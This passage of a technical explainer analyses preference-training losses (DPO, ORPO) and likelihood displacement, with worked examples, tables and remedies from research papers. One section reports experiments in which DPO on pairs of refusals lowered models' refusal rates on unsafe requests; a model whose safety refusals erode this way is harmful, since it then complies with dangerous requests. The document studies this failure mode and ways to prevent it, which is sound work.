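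$$r(x,y) = \beta \Big[ \log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \Big]$$

*Z* is a sum over all possible responses, so no one can compute it. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt and cancels out when one reward is subtracted from the other. The standard model of human preferences, named after Bradley and Terry, needs only that difference. It gives the probability that a judge prefers the chosen response as $\sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into a probability. Putting these together gives the DPO loss:

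$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Rearranging the logarithms makes it much shorter:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \, (m - m_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Here *m* is the preference margin and $m_{\text{ref}}$ is the margin in the reference model. The DPO loss therefore depends on the two responses only through how much the margin has grown since training began.

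The reference model is usually the model after SFT. No such model existed for HH-RLHF, so Rafailov and colleagues made one by running SFT on the chosen responses. In the experiments described earlier, the same procedure raised the probability of the rejected responses. DPO therefore starts from a model in which this rise has already happened and works against it.

The parameter β determines how far the margin must grow to reduce the loss by a given amount. Reducing the loss from its starting value of 0.69 to 0.05 requires the margin to grow by about 30 if β is 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used, but only by about 6 if β is 0.5, their setting for summarization. A small β therefore allows larger departures from the reference model, as it does in RLHF.

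*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the reference model. In practice the constraint is loose, because the loss compares the model with the reference model only on the two responses in each pair, and it keeps falling, ever more slowly, as the margin grows. How far the model moves from the reference model also depends on the learning rate and on when the developer stops training.

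### What one DPO step changes

The gradient of the loss shows how the update treats the two responses:

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta \, \sigma\big(-\beta (m - m_{\text{ref}})\big) \Big[ \nabla \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_r \mid x) \Big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with equal weight. The σ factor sets that weight for each pair, starting at 0.5. With β at 0.1, it falls to about 0.05 once the margin has grown by 30 and rises to about 0.95 if the margin has shrunk by 30. Pairs the model has already separated well have little further effect. Rafailov and colleagues credit this factor with preventing the kind of breakdown that produced the endless "when".

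DPO pushes some parts of the rejected response down more than others. If both responses open with the same words, those tokens have the same log-probabilities in both, so their gradients cancel and DPO pushes the shared opening neither up nor down. SFT, by contrast, makes a shared opening more probable.

At the first token where the responses differ, DPO raises the chosen token's logit and lowers the rejected token's logit by the same amount. SFT lowers a wrong token's logit only in proportion to its probability, so DPO pushes rare mistakes down much more strongly. After that token, the two responses have different contexts, and DPO lowers the logit of each remaining token in the rejected response given the tokens before it, even if the token is harmless.

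### Low loss, likely rejected response

The loss depends only on the change in margin, so very different outcomes can give it the same value. In the earlier example, the chosen and rejected responses start at −120 and −130, and β is 0.1.

| Chosen | Rejected | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −120 (start) | −130 (start) | 10 | 0.69 |
| −140 | −180 | 40 | 0.05 |
| −100 | −140 | 40 | 0.05 |
| −80 | −120 | 40 | 0.05 |

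In the second row the chosen response has become less probable than it was at the start, and in the last row the rejected one has become more probable. The loss is the same in these rows as in the third, where both responses moved in the intended direction.

The rejected response can even remain more probable than the preferred one. In the earlier example, the warm reply had a log-probability of −90 and the shorter blunt one −60, a margin of −30. If DPO raises this margin to −5, the loss falls to 0.08 and the pair has little further effect on training, although the blunt reply is still about 148 times as probable as the warm one.

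A small enough step on a single pair always widens that pair's margin, but it may not raise the chosen response's log-probability or lower the rejected one's, because the two responses share parameters and changing one also changes the other. The probability of the chosen response can fall while the loss improves, a common effect called likelihood displacement.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that a model can learn to rank responses without learning to write correct ones. They trained Pythia-1B with this kind of loss on descriptions of graphs (networks of points joined by lines). The chosen response in each pair was a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route that passes through every point once, and the rejected response was an ordering of the points that didn't form such a route. The trained model ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly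 on new graphs, but it never wrote a correct route itself, even for graphs from the training data.

They also proved that such a gap is possible. If the implied reward of every correct response exceeds that of every incorrect one by δ, the total probability of correct responses may still have grown by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 when δ is 1 and β is 0.1. If the reference model wrote a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, a model that ranks every correct response above every incorrect one might still write a correct answer only once in 45 million.

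In most conversational tasks, however, a model can already write acceptable replies after SFT, and DPO does change what users see. In the summarization test, Rafailov and colleagues sampled summaries and had GPT-4 compare them with the dataset's reference summaries. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the comparisons, and those from proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning method in RLHF, won 57%. Human judges also preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. Further SFT on only the chosen summaries did not significantly improve the starting model. These results are better evidence that rejected responses are useful than plots of margins are, though they come from DPO's inventors and from models with at most 6 billion parameters.

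Other preference losses change part of this method. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) doesn't need pairs, so a developer can use responses marked only as good or bad. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) drops the reference model and compares average log-probabilities per token, so that length alone doesn't help or hurt a response.

### ORPO adds the comparison to SFT

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), the method that Hong and colleagues proposed after seeing rejected responses rise during SFT, adds a comparison to the SFT loss itself:

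$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda L_{\text{OR}}$$

The first term is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the chosen response, averaged over its tokens. The second term compares the chosen and rejected responses, and λ sets its weight. The loss uses no reference model, and training can start from a model that has only been pretrained.

ORPO first converts the average log-probability of a response back into a number between 0 and 1:

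$$P(y \mid x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The three-token response from the beginning, with token probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, has a full probability of 0.09 but a *P* of 0.45. The odds of a response are then

$$\text{odds}(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{1 - P(y \mid x)}$$

*P* is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, not the probability of the full response. Hong and colleagues' explanation that odds of *k* mean the model is *k* times as likely to write the response as not to write it is therefore incorrect. For example, a 100-token response with a *P* of 0.5 has odds of 1, but the model would write it less than once in 10³⁰ attempts.

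Averaging also makes the odds differ from the probability here. Without it, π would be the full probability of the response, which is close to 0 for any long response, so the odds, π/(1 − π), would almost equal π.

The comparison uses the odds ratio, OR, which is the odds of the chosen response divided by the odds of the rejected one:

$$L_{\text{OR}} = -\log \sigma(\log \text{OR}) = \log\left(1 + \frac{1}{\text{OR}}\right)$$

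The odds-ratio loss falls as the odds of the chosen response rise relative to those of the rejected one. Like DPO's loss, it compares the two responses, so it doesn't determine the probability of either on its own. The SFT term raises the probability of the chosen response.

### The gradient of the odds-ratio term

The gradient takes two steps. The log-odds are log *P* − log(1 − *P*), and differentiating with respect to log *P* gives

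$$\frac{\partial \log \text{odds}}{\partial \log P} = 1 + \frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{1}{1-P}$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to log OR is −1/(1 + OR). Multiplying the two gives

$$\nabla L_{\text{OR}} = -\frac{1}{1 + \text{OR}} \left[ \frac{\nabla \log P(y_c \mid x)}{1 - P(y_c \mid x)} - \frac{\nabla \log P(y_r \mid x)}{1 - P(y_r \mid x)} \right]$$

The factor in front works like the σ factor in DPO. It is close to 1 when the model strongly favors the rejected response and close to 0 when it strongly favors the chosen one. The factor 1/(1 − *P*) strengthens the push on a response that already has a high *P*.

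Hong and colleagues omit a minus sign at the start of their derivation, so their formula has the opposite sign from the one here. A model that followed their formula literally would learn to prefer rejected responses. In their preprint, they also write that 1/(1 − *P*) amplifies the gradient when *P* is low, which they correct to "high" in the published version. Training software normally computes gradients directly from the loss, so neither error should have affected the experiments.

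For a pair in which *P* is 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, the odds ratio is 1.5, and the odds-ratio loss is 0.51. The factor 1/(1 + OR) is 0.4. Dividing it by each response's 1 − *P* gives a weight of 0.8 for the push up on the chosen response and 0.67 for the push down on the rejected one. λ then scales both weights. The SFT term adds a weight of 1 to the push up on the chosen response, regardless of λ.

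Pushing up the chosen response can also change the probability of the rejected one. The spillover is this change as a share of the effect that an equally weighted push on the rejected response itself would have. With SFT alone, any positive spillover makes the rejected response more probable, but with ORPO the rejected response becomes less probable if the spillover stays below a limit.

| λ | Push up on chosen | Push down on rejected | Rejected response falls if spillover is below |
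|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 0.07 | 6% |
| 0.25 | 1.20 | 0.17 | 14% |
| 1.0 | 1.80 | 0.67 | 37% |

At λ = 0.1, the upward push is 16 times as strong as the downward one, so even a slight similarity between the responses raises the rejected one's probability. At λ = 1.0, the ratio is less than 3. The limits are about the same if *P* is 0.1 for both responses, which is closer to the values early in the OPT-350M experiment.

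### One step of each method

The earlier example, in which a pretrained model is about to write another question instead of a reply, shows what each of the two terms does. Here the chosen response is the first word of the friendly reply, and the rejected response is the first word of the curt one. The next table compares one SFT step with one DPO step, both taken directly on the logits. The DPO step is scaled to raise the friendly word's logit as much as the SFT step does.

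| After one step of | Second question | Friendly word | Curt word |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| SFT | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| DPO | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| ORPO, λ = 0.1 | 67% | 25% | 8% |
| ORPO, λ = 1.0 | 60% | 36% | 5% |

DPO makes the curt word much less likely but hardly affects the second question, which is the most common fault, because it isn't part of the preference pair. This is one reason developers usually run SFT before DPO. ORPO with λ = 1.0 makes the second question much less likely and keeps the curt word's probability just below its starting point. With λ = 0.1, ORPO does little more than SFT, and the curt word's probability still rises, though slightly less than under SFT.

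### Why odds and not probabilities?

Hong and colleagues use the odds ratio instead of the ratio of the two probabilities *P* because, they argue, the probability ratio suppresses rejected responses too severely when the model is learning a new domain at the same time. To illustrate, they drew pairs of random numbers between 0 and 1 and showed that the log odds ratio takes a wider range of values than the log probability ratio. A smaller gap in *P* is therefore enough to make the loss low when the loss uses odds.

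That illustration overstates the difference, because *P* isn't spread evenly between 0 and 1 in practice. For average log-probabilities between −2.5 and −1, which cover much of their plots, *P* is between 0.08 and 0.37 and 1/(1 − *P*) is between 1.09 and 1.58, so odds and probabilities behave rather similarly in this range.

The difference grows once the model separates the responses well, because the push from the odds ratio, though no gentler at first, weakens sooner. If *P* is 0.8 for the chosen response and 0.05 for the rejected one, the weight of the push on the rejected response is about 0.014 with the odds ratio and 0.059 with the probability ratio, more than four times as much.

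This fits an experiment by Hong and colleagues, who trained with each ratio on UltraFeedback using the same settings. The average log-probability of the rejected responses quickly dropped below −4 with the probability ratio, but with the odds ratio it dropped that low only after the model had begun to overfit.

### Does ORPO lower the probability of rejected responses?

ORPO's preference loss lowers the probability of rejected responses if its weight, λ, is large enough. When Hong and colleagues repeated their OPT-350M experiment on HH-RLHF using ORPO with λ = 1.0, the rejected responses became less probable as the odds ratio rose. They also report that the chosen responses did about as well as under SFT alone. This can be true only of the trend, since the average log-probabilities run from about −2.5 to −2.2 in the SFT plot and from about −1.8 to −0.9 in the ORPO plot.

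The models that made ORPO known used much smaller values of λ: 0.25 for Phi-2 (a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters), 0.2 for Llama-2 7B, and 0.1 for Mistral 7B. In an appendix to the paper, Hong and colleagues show how much λ matters by training Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with three different values and tracking the average log-probabilities.

| λ | Chosen responses | Rejected responses |
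|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Rose | Did not fall, and stayed close to the chosen ones |
| 0.5 | Rose | Fell |
| 1.0 | Fell | Fell further |

At the setting that gave the best reported results, then, ORPO didn't make the rejected responses less probable than they were before training. It may have kept their probability from rising as far as it would have under SFT, but the appendix has no SFT run for comparison. At λ = 1.0, the chosen responses became less probable too, so ORPO can also cause likelihood displacement, even though its loss contains an SFT term that pushes their probability up.

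On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 scores, raising the penalty's weight λ from 0.1 to 1.0 improved the model's results on role-play, the humanities and science but worsened them on math, reasoning and extracting information. Hong and colleagues suggest that a large margin adapts the model too closely to the chosen responses in the dataset, which suits open-ended questions more than those with a single right answer.

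### How good are the resulting models?

Hong and colleagues tested the models on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a version of GPT-4 picks the better of two replies to an instruction. Version 1.0 compares the model's replies with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and version 2.0 compares them with GPT-4's. The table gives the share of comparisons that Phi-2 won after training on UltraFeedback.

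| Training | AlpacaEval 1.0 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 48.4% | 0.1% |
| SFT, then DPO | 50.6% | 0.8% |
| ORPO | 71.8% | 6.4% |

ORPO's lead is far too large to be chance, but part of it may come from longer training. SFT made one pass over the data and DPO up to three more, while ORPO could make up to ten. In each case, Hong and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out data. DPO's gain over SFT on version 1.0 is 2.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.8 points on each score, so DPO may have barely worked in this setup.

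The comparison with Llama-2 7B has a more obvious problem, which is that Hong and colleagues could not evaluate the output of the model they trained with one pass of SFT and three of DPO. ORPO on the same base model won 81.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 1.0, against 71.3% for Meta's own chat version. The DPO failure probably came from a fault in that particular training run, since SFT followed by DPO works well elsewhere, but they take it as support for ORPO. Zephyr-β, which another group trained from Mistral 7B with SFT and then DPO, scored 90.6% on the same benchmark, and the better of the two Mistral models trained with ORPO scored 91.4%. The ORPO model needed less data, about 61,000 examples, whereas Zephyr-β also trained on 200,000 conversations during SFT.

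In experiments with small OPT models, ORPO's advantage over DPO grew with model size. The table shows how often a reward model trained on the same preference data scored the ORPO model's reply above the reply from a model trained with SFT and then DPO.

| Model size | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 41.7% | 48.8% |
| 350 million | 49.4% | 50.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 70.9% | 57.8% |

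DPO beat ORPO at the smallest model size, roughly tied with it at the middle one, and lost to it at the largest. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the largest is tiny by current standards. ORPO's advantage over SFT alone is clearer, since it won between 69% and 84% of comparisons at every size. ORPO therefore improved the model's replies by the dataset's standard, but these comparisons don't measure how much of the improvement came from pushing rejected responses down.

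ORPO trains faster than DPO. One pass over UltraFeedback with Mistral 7B on two GPUs took 5.5 hours with ORPO and 12.6 hours with DPO, not counting the SFT that precedes DPO. Most of the difference arises because ORPO doesn't run a reference model alongside the model being trained.

Phi-2 also gave less varied answers to the same prompt when trained with ORPO than with DPO. Hong and colleagues sampled five replies to each of 160 instructions and measured how similar the replies were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.89 with ORPO and 0.80 with DPO. But replies to different prompts were less alike with ORPO (0.52 against 0.60), which they read as a sign that the model follows each instruction more specifically. The SFT term may explain the narrower range of replies to a single prompt, because it keeps raising the probability of one answer per prompt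 throughout training. Up to ten passes over the data would strengthen that effect.

All of these comparisons come from the paper that introduced ORPO. A fairer test would train SFT, DPO and ORPO on the same data for the same number of passes, tune β and λ with equal care, and have people judge sampled replies. It would also include ORPO with λ set to zero, which is plain SFT, because only the difference between that run and the regular ORPO run shows what the penalty on rejected responses contributes.

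## Can preference training itself raise undesired responses?

Preference training can make undesired responses more likely. A loss such as DPO's falls whenever the margin between the chosen and rejected responses grows, even if the chosen response becomes less probable. When both become less probable, other responses must gain probability, and these may include undesired ones because the loss has no term for them.

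Razin and colleagues consider this likelihood displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In *DPO-Shift* (2025), DPO also lowered the average log-probability of the chosen responses across a test set, so the effect isn't limited to the training examples.

### The squeezing effect

Suppose a model gives four tokens the probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training lowers the last one. The calculation is the same as for SFT, but with the sign reversed. The last token's logit falls by 1 minus its probability, and every other logit rises in proportion to its token's probability. The table shows one step of size 1, applied directly to the logits.

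| Token | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.803 |
| Second | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.139 |
| Third | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.056 |
| Fourth | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

The second token was not targeted and its logit rose, but it still loses almost a third of its probability because the first token's logit rose more. The first token gains 0.103 in probability. The fourth token, which started with a probability of only 0.01, supplies 0.008 of that gain, and the second and third tokens supply the rest.

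Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove for a simple classifier that the token under the downward push always becomes less likely and that the most likely of the other tokens always becomes more likely. For a small step of size η against token *r*, the log-probability of any other token *i* changes by roughly

$$\Delta \log p_i \approx \eta \Big( p_i + p_r - \sum_j p_j^2 \Big)$$

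In the example the sum of squares is 0.538, so a token gains only if its probability is above 0.528, which is true only of the first. If training instead pushes down the first token, which the model was likely to write, one step lowers it from 0.70 to 0.60, and the other three rise to 0.28, 0.11 and 0.012. Squeezing is therefore worst when the rejected response was already improbable.

DPO also pushes up the probability of the chosen response, which partly cancels the squeezing. At the first token where the two responses differ, the upward push on the chosen token and the downward push on the rejected one are equally strong and act in the same context, so their effects on all other tokens cancel. Squeezing begins after that point, in contexts that occur only in the rejected response. It can lower the probability of the chosen response only by carrying over to similar contexts there.

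### Where the probability goes during DPO

When Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on the small models from their SFT experiments, every type of response they tracked became less probable. Rejected responses lost probability fastest, and their rewordings lost it more slowly. Chosen responses lost less probability than their rewordings did, because DPO pushes up the probability of only the exact wording in the dataset. The decline was steeper after longer SFT.

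To find out where the probability had gone, they fed the model the chosen response up to each position, recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token, and added these up. During eight epochs of DPO, the sum rose from −113 to −63. The log-probability of the chosen responses had risen less during SFT, from −130 to −90.

For a response of 100 tokens, this would mean the typical probability of the most likely token rose from about 32% to 53%. The chosen response lost probability over the same period, so at many positions its token can't have been the most likely one. DPO had raised the probability of what the model was already most likely to write, regardless of its quality.

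The model wouldn't necessarily produce the string of top choices, because each choice follows the words of the chosen response rather than the model's own previous choices. The measurement shows only that the probabilities became more concentrated. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training, but their curves don't test this explanation.

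### How preferring "No" over "Never" can produce "Yes"

Razin and colleagues found displacement in a much simpler setting. They had a model say, in a single token, whether it agreed with a statement. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt with one pair, such as "No" (chosen) and "Never" (rejected). They repeated each test with ten different prompts and recorded the largest drop in the chosen token's probability.

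| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Some of the tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |

The last row shows a benign case, in which the model stopped writing "Yes" with a capital letter but mostly moved to other spellings of the word. In the other rows, the two tokens had similar meanings, and some of the probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning. The same kind of displacement occurred in models that had not gone through SFT, so SFT can't be the only cause.

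Squeezing alone can't explain these results, because both tokens follow the same prompt and their effects on the other logits should cancel. That cancellation assumes that training can set each logit separately. In a real model, the logit of a token is the inner product of two lists of numbers, the features of the context and the token's own list, called its unembedding. When training changes the features, it changes every logit at once. For token *z*, the change is proportional to

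$$\langle W_z, \; W_{c} - W_{r} \rangle$$

where *W* is a token's unembedding and *c* and *r* stand for the chosen and rejected tokens. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two lists point in the same direction.

In a simplified example, each unembedding is a single number for how strongly the word expresses agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. "No" minus "Never" is +1, so the features move towards agreement. With a step of size 1, the logit of "Yes" rises by 1, that of "No" falls by 1 and that of "Never" falls by 2. If the probabilities start at 85% for "No", 10% for "Never" and 5% for "Yes", then "No" falls to about 68%, "Never" falls to about 3% and "Yes" rises to about 29%. The logit margin of "No" over "Never" has grown by 1, as DPO is designed to do, but "Yes" is now almost six times as likely.

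Real unembeddings have thousands of numbers. Subtracting one token's unembedding from another's largely removes what the two tokens have in common, so the difference can point in a direction that has little to do with the meaning of either. This difference determines which tokens gain probability.

### A score for pairs that are too similar

For responses with many tokens, the features of each context matter as well. Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_c$ be the sum of the features at every position of the chosen response, and $H_r$ the same sum for the rejected response:

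$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

The first term roughly measures how much pushing down the rejected response also pushes down the chosen one. The second roughly measures how much pushing up the chosen response raises its own probability. If the features of the chosen response sum to (3, 1) and those of the rejected response to (4, 2), the score is 14 − 10 = 4. If the rejected response's features instead sum to (1, 3), the score is 6 − 10 = −4, and the chosen response is less likely to lose probability.

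The derivation assumes that training can adjust the features directly, which is a considerable simplification, so it needs to be tested against real training runs. For OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, the researchers scored and ranked every pair in a preference dataset, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. On UltraFeedback, the ranking matched the outcome perfectly. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores.

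Two simpler measures of similarity failed to predict displacement: edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, and a comparison of only the features at the end of each response. A pair of responses can therefore look different to a reader and still cause displacement.

The score depends partly on response length. The features of different contexts usually point in similar directions, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the first part of the formula. The researchers corrected for length when they used the score to select training data.

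### Training a model to refuse can make it comply

The refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues shows that displacement can change what a model does. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, which already refused most unsafe requests, and sampled two replies to each request from SORRY-Bench. A judge model labeled each reply as a refusal or not. If only one reply was a refusal, it became the chosen response. If both were refusals or neither was, a reward model picked the better one.

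After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on requests the models had not trained on. A tradeoff between safety and helpfulness does not explain the drop, because nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness.

For more than 70% of the requests, both replies were refusals. On these pairs, DPO taught the model to prefer one refusal over another, like preferring "No" over "Never", and probability moved to harmful answers that were in neither reply. Training only on pairs of refusals was enough to lower the refusal rate. Training only on pairs of non-refusals also lowered it, but this is less surprising because the chosen response was itself a compliant answer.

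The size of the drop varies a lot. When Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Gemma-2B-IT in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, the refusal rate on the training requests fell only from 80.5% to 77.0% after one epoch of DPO. Differences in training length or learning rate could explain the smaller drop.

### When displacement does no harm

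DPO has improved many models even though displacement is common, which Razin and colleagues take as a sign that displacement is often benign. For example, a question about how to prepare for a presentation has many good answers. If the warm reply in the dataset loses probability to other warm replies, the user still gets a warm reply.

Some of the fall in the probability of chosen responses during preference training may be a correction, because SFT on those responses makes their exact wording much more probable than other good wordings. According to *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), Rafailov and colleagues predicted on theoretical grounds in 2024 that DPO would lower the probability of chosen responses.

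Math is a harder case because most possible solutions are wrong. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this point and lists several papers in which DPO made models worse at math and reasoning. If a correct solution loses probability, few other correct ones can gain it.

The problem also occurs outside DPO, in group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In this form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, and training pushes up the probability of those that score above the group's average and pushes down the rest. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that the probability of correct answers often barely rose during this training, or even fell.

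### Adding an NLL term

If chosen responses lose probability because the loss doesn't reward a high one, the obvious remedy is to add a term that does. Pang and colleagues added the SFT loss on the chosen response to the DPO loss, divided by the number of tokens *T*:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{T} \log \pi(y_c \mid x)$$

They set α to 1 and β to 0.1. With the pairs of correct and incorrect GSM8K solutions described earlier, one round of training gave Llama-2-70B-chat these scores:

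| Training | Test problems solved |
|---|---|
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3% |
| DPO with the NLL term | 73.1% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO with the NLL term | 73.1% |

Plain DPO did worse than SFT alone. During plain DPO, the chosen solutions lost probability, especially if the model had gone through SFT first. With the NLL term, the chosen solutions gained probability and the incorrect ones lost it. The margin grew in all these DPO runs, so it would not have been enough to tell which model was better at math.

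The 11-point gain over plain DPO is far too large to be chance. It can't come from SFT on the correct solutions alone, since running SFT separately, with or without DPO afterwards, helped much less. In later rounds, the model wrote new solutions for the next set of pairs, and the score rose to 78.0%, 81.1% and then 81.6%. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round reached only 74.8%, so training on new solutions in later rounds helped more than adding pairs to the first.

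Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, object that a fixed NLL weight comes to dominate training. The upward push on the chosen response has the weight

$$\beta \, \sigma\big(-\beta(m - m_{\text{ref}})\big) + \alpha$$

The first part starts at β/2 and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows, while α stays the same. If β is 0.1 and α is 1, the NLL part is already 20 times as strong at the start. The model could then overfit the chosen responses and drift far from the reference model.

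This calculation assumes that the NLL term isn't divided by length. Pang and colleagues do divide it, so for a 100-token response the NLL term has a weight of 0.01, while the preference term starts at 0.05. The NLL term outweighs the preference term only after the margin has grown by about 22. The objection still holds late in training, but dividing by length delays the problem considerably.

To test their argument, Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs. With the NLL term, the probability of the chosen responses approached 100%, and the model moved far from the reference model, as it also did with plain DPO. Training for that many epochs on so little data would probably cause memorization with any fixed SFT term, so the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary training.

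The NLL term had mixed results on benchmarks. The same group trained the small model on a reasoning dataset, and it solved 26.9% of GSM8K problems with the term and 27.5% without it, a difference well within what chance could produce. On an instruction-following test, the term raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 72.7 to 73.5. Neither result is close to the gain that Pang and colleagues found, and each comes from a single run.

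Keeping chosen responses probable also doesn't prevent all side effects. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* studies DPO with an SFT term. The chosen responses stayed almost exactly as probable as in the reference model, and the rejected ones became much less probable. The model still got worse at some tasks the training didn't target.

### Weakening the push on rejected responses

Other remedies weaken the downward push on rejected responses, particularly those that are already improbable. Cho and colleagues replace the rejected response's probability in the DPO loss with an average of its current probability and its probability under the reference model. With equal weights, this average cannot fall below half the reference value, so making the rejected response less likely can add at most log 2, or about 0.69, to the margin in the loss. Nearly all further increase in the margin must come from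 making the chosen response more likely. For long responses, the method therefore probably behaves much like SFT on the chosen response, with a push against the rejected response that fades as that response becomes less likely.

On the math test, the small model solved 29.9% of the problems when trained with this method and 27.5% when trained with DPO. On the instruction test, the larger model scored 74.3 with this method, the highest score among the four methods compared at that size.

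*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected response's term by a weight that approaches zero as that response's average log-probability per token falls. On MMMU, a benchmark of questions about images, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 71.8% with SFT, 71.1% with plain DPO and 74.6% with this method. The method also includes a modified SFT stage, but the paper reports that most of the improvement comes from the weight.

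Zhang and colleagues write that the SFT stage keeps bad answers from becoming too improbable, but the penalty in their formula applies when bad answers become too probable. Anyone reproducing the result would need to check which version the experiments used.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) also reduces the push according to how probable the rejected response currently is. As a side effect, the loss on a pair with a reduced push levels off later, so the model keeps learning from the chosen response for longer. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that displacement is concentrated in a few unusually improbable tokens and adds a penalty for changes in the pair's total probability. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead changes the measure of distance from the reference model in DPO's derivation to obtain losses that resist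 displacement.

With so many variants, one can easily beat DPO on some test by luck. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* reports that a 2026 study by Li compared 20 variants with plain DPO and found that none did better after correction for the number of comparisons.

### Choosing pairs that differ enough

Developers can also keep the loss unchanged and remove the pairs that cause the refusal rate to drop. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of their refusal pairs with the lowest CHES scores, corrected for length. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping all the pairs and adding an SFT term also prevented the drop, but filtering led to a higher refusal rate.

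The filter mostly removed pairs in which both responses were refusals or neither was. A developer could achieve much of the same effect without computing any features, by keeping only pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal. The score would be more useful in tasks where no simple label separates the two responses.

The filtering worked when the researchers kept up to 15% of the pairs, but the refusal rate dropped again when they kept more. A team that had paid for human ratings would have to throw most of them away.

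Ren and Sutherland's analysis suggests sampling the responses from the model itself, because these on-policy responses are more probable to begin with and pushing them down should cause less squeezing. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, compared two DPO runs on Mistral-7B-Instruct, both using UltraFeedback's prompts. One run used the dataset's responses, which came from other models, and the other used the model's own. The same reward model ranked the responses in both runs.

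| Responses | AlpacaEval 2.0 | AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From other models | 16.4% | 20.8% | 13.6% | 1,623 |
| From the model itself | 25.2% | 23.7% | 17.6% | 2,198 |

The model did better on every test after training on its own responses, but it also wrote much longer replies, which automatic judges tend to favor. When the benchmark corrects for length, the win-rate advantage shrinks from about 9 points to 3. Win rates alone can't show whether less squeezing caused the improvement.

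On-policy data did not prevent displacement in the refusal experiment, where the model itself generated every pair, or in the math experiment, where it generated most of the solutions. When Razin and colleagues used human-labeled responses from many different models, the chosen responses gained probability and the refusal rate did not fall.

This is probably because on-policy pairs reduce one cause of displacement and strengthen the other. Shen and colleagues found that a model's own responses had much higher log-probabilities than responses from other models, but the chosen and rejected responses were also much more similar to each other. The best pairs would contain responses that are probable under the current model but clearly different from each other, such as when the model refuses a request in one sample and complies in another.

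A small experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also points to similarity between responses as a factor. One training step on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen response, lowered that of the rejected one and hardly affected that of an unrelated third response. The paper suggests that spillover between responses with related meanings may cause displacement.

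### Running SFT on both responses first

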